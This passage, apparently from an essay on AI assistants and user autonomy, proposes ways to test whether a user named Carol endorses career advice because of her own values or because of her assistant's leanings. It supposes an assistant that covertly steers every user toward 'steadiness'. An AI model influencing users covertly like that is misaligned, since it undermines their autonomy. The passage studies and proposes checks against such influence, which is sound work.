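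Developers can also make endorsement more informative by getting some of it from outside the conversation. An assistant could ask Carol what she wants from work before it says anything about the options, and keep her answer for comparison. It could encourage her to talk to a former trainee or to her sister. Researchers could randomly assign users to assistants with different leanings and see whether they endorse whatever their assistant favoured. If they do, their endorsement mostly reflects the assistant. Colburn's idea of covert influence suggests that someone could check Carol's own endorsement by telling her that the assistant tends to praise steadiness in everyone who uses it, and then asking again why she would rather not apply.
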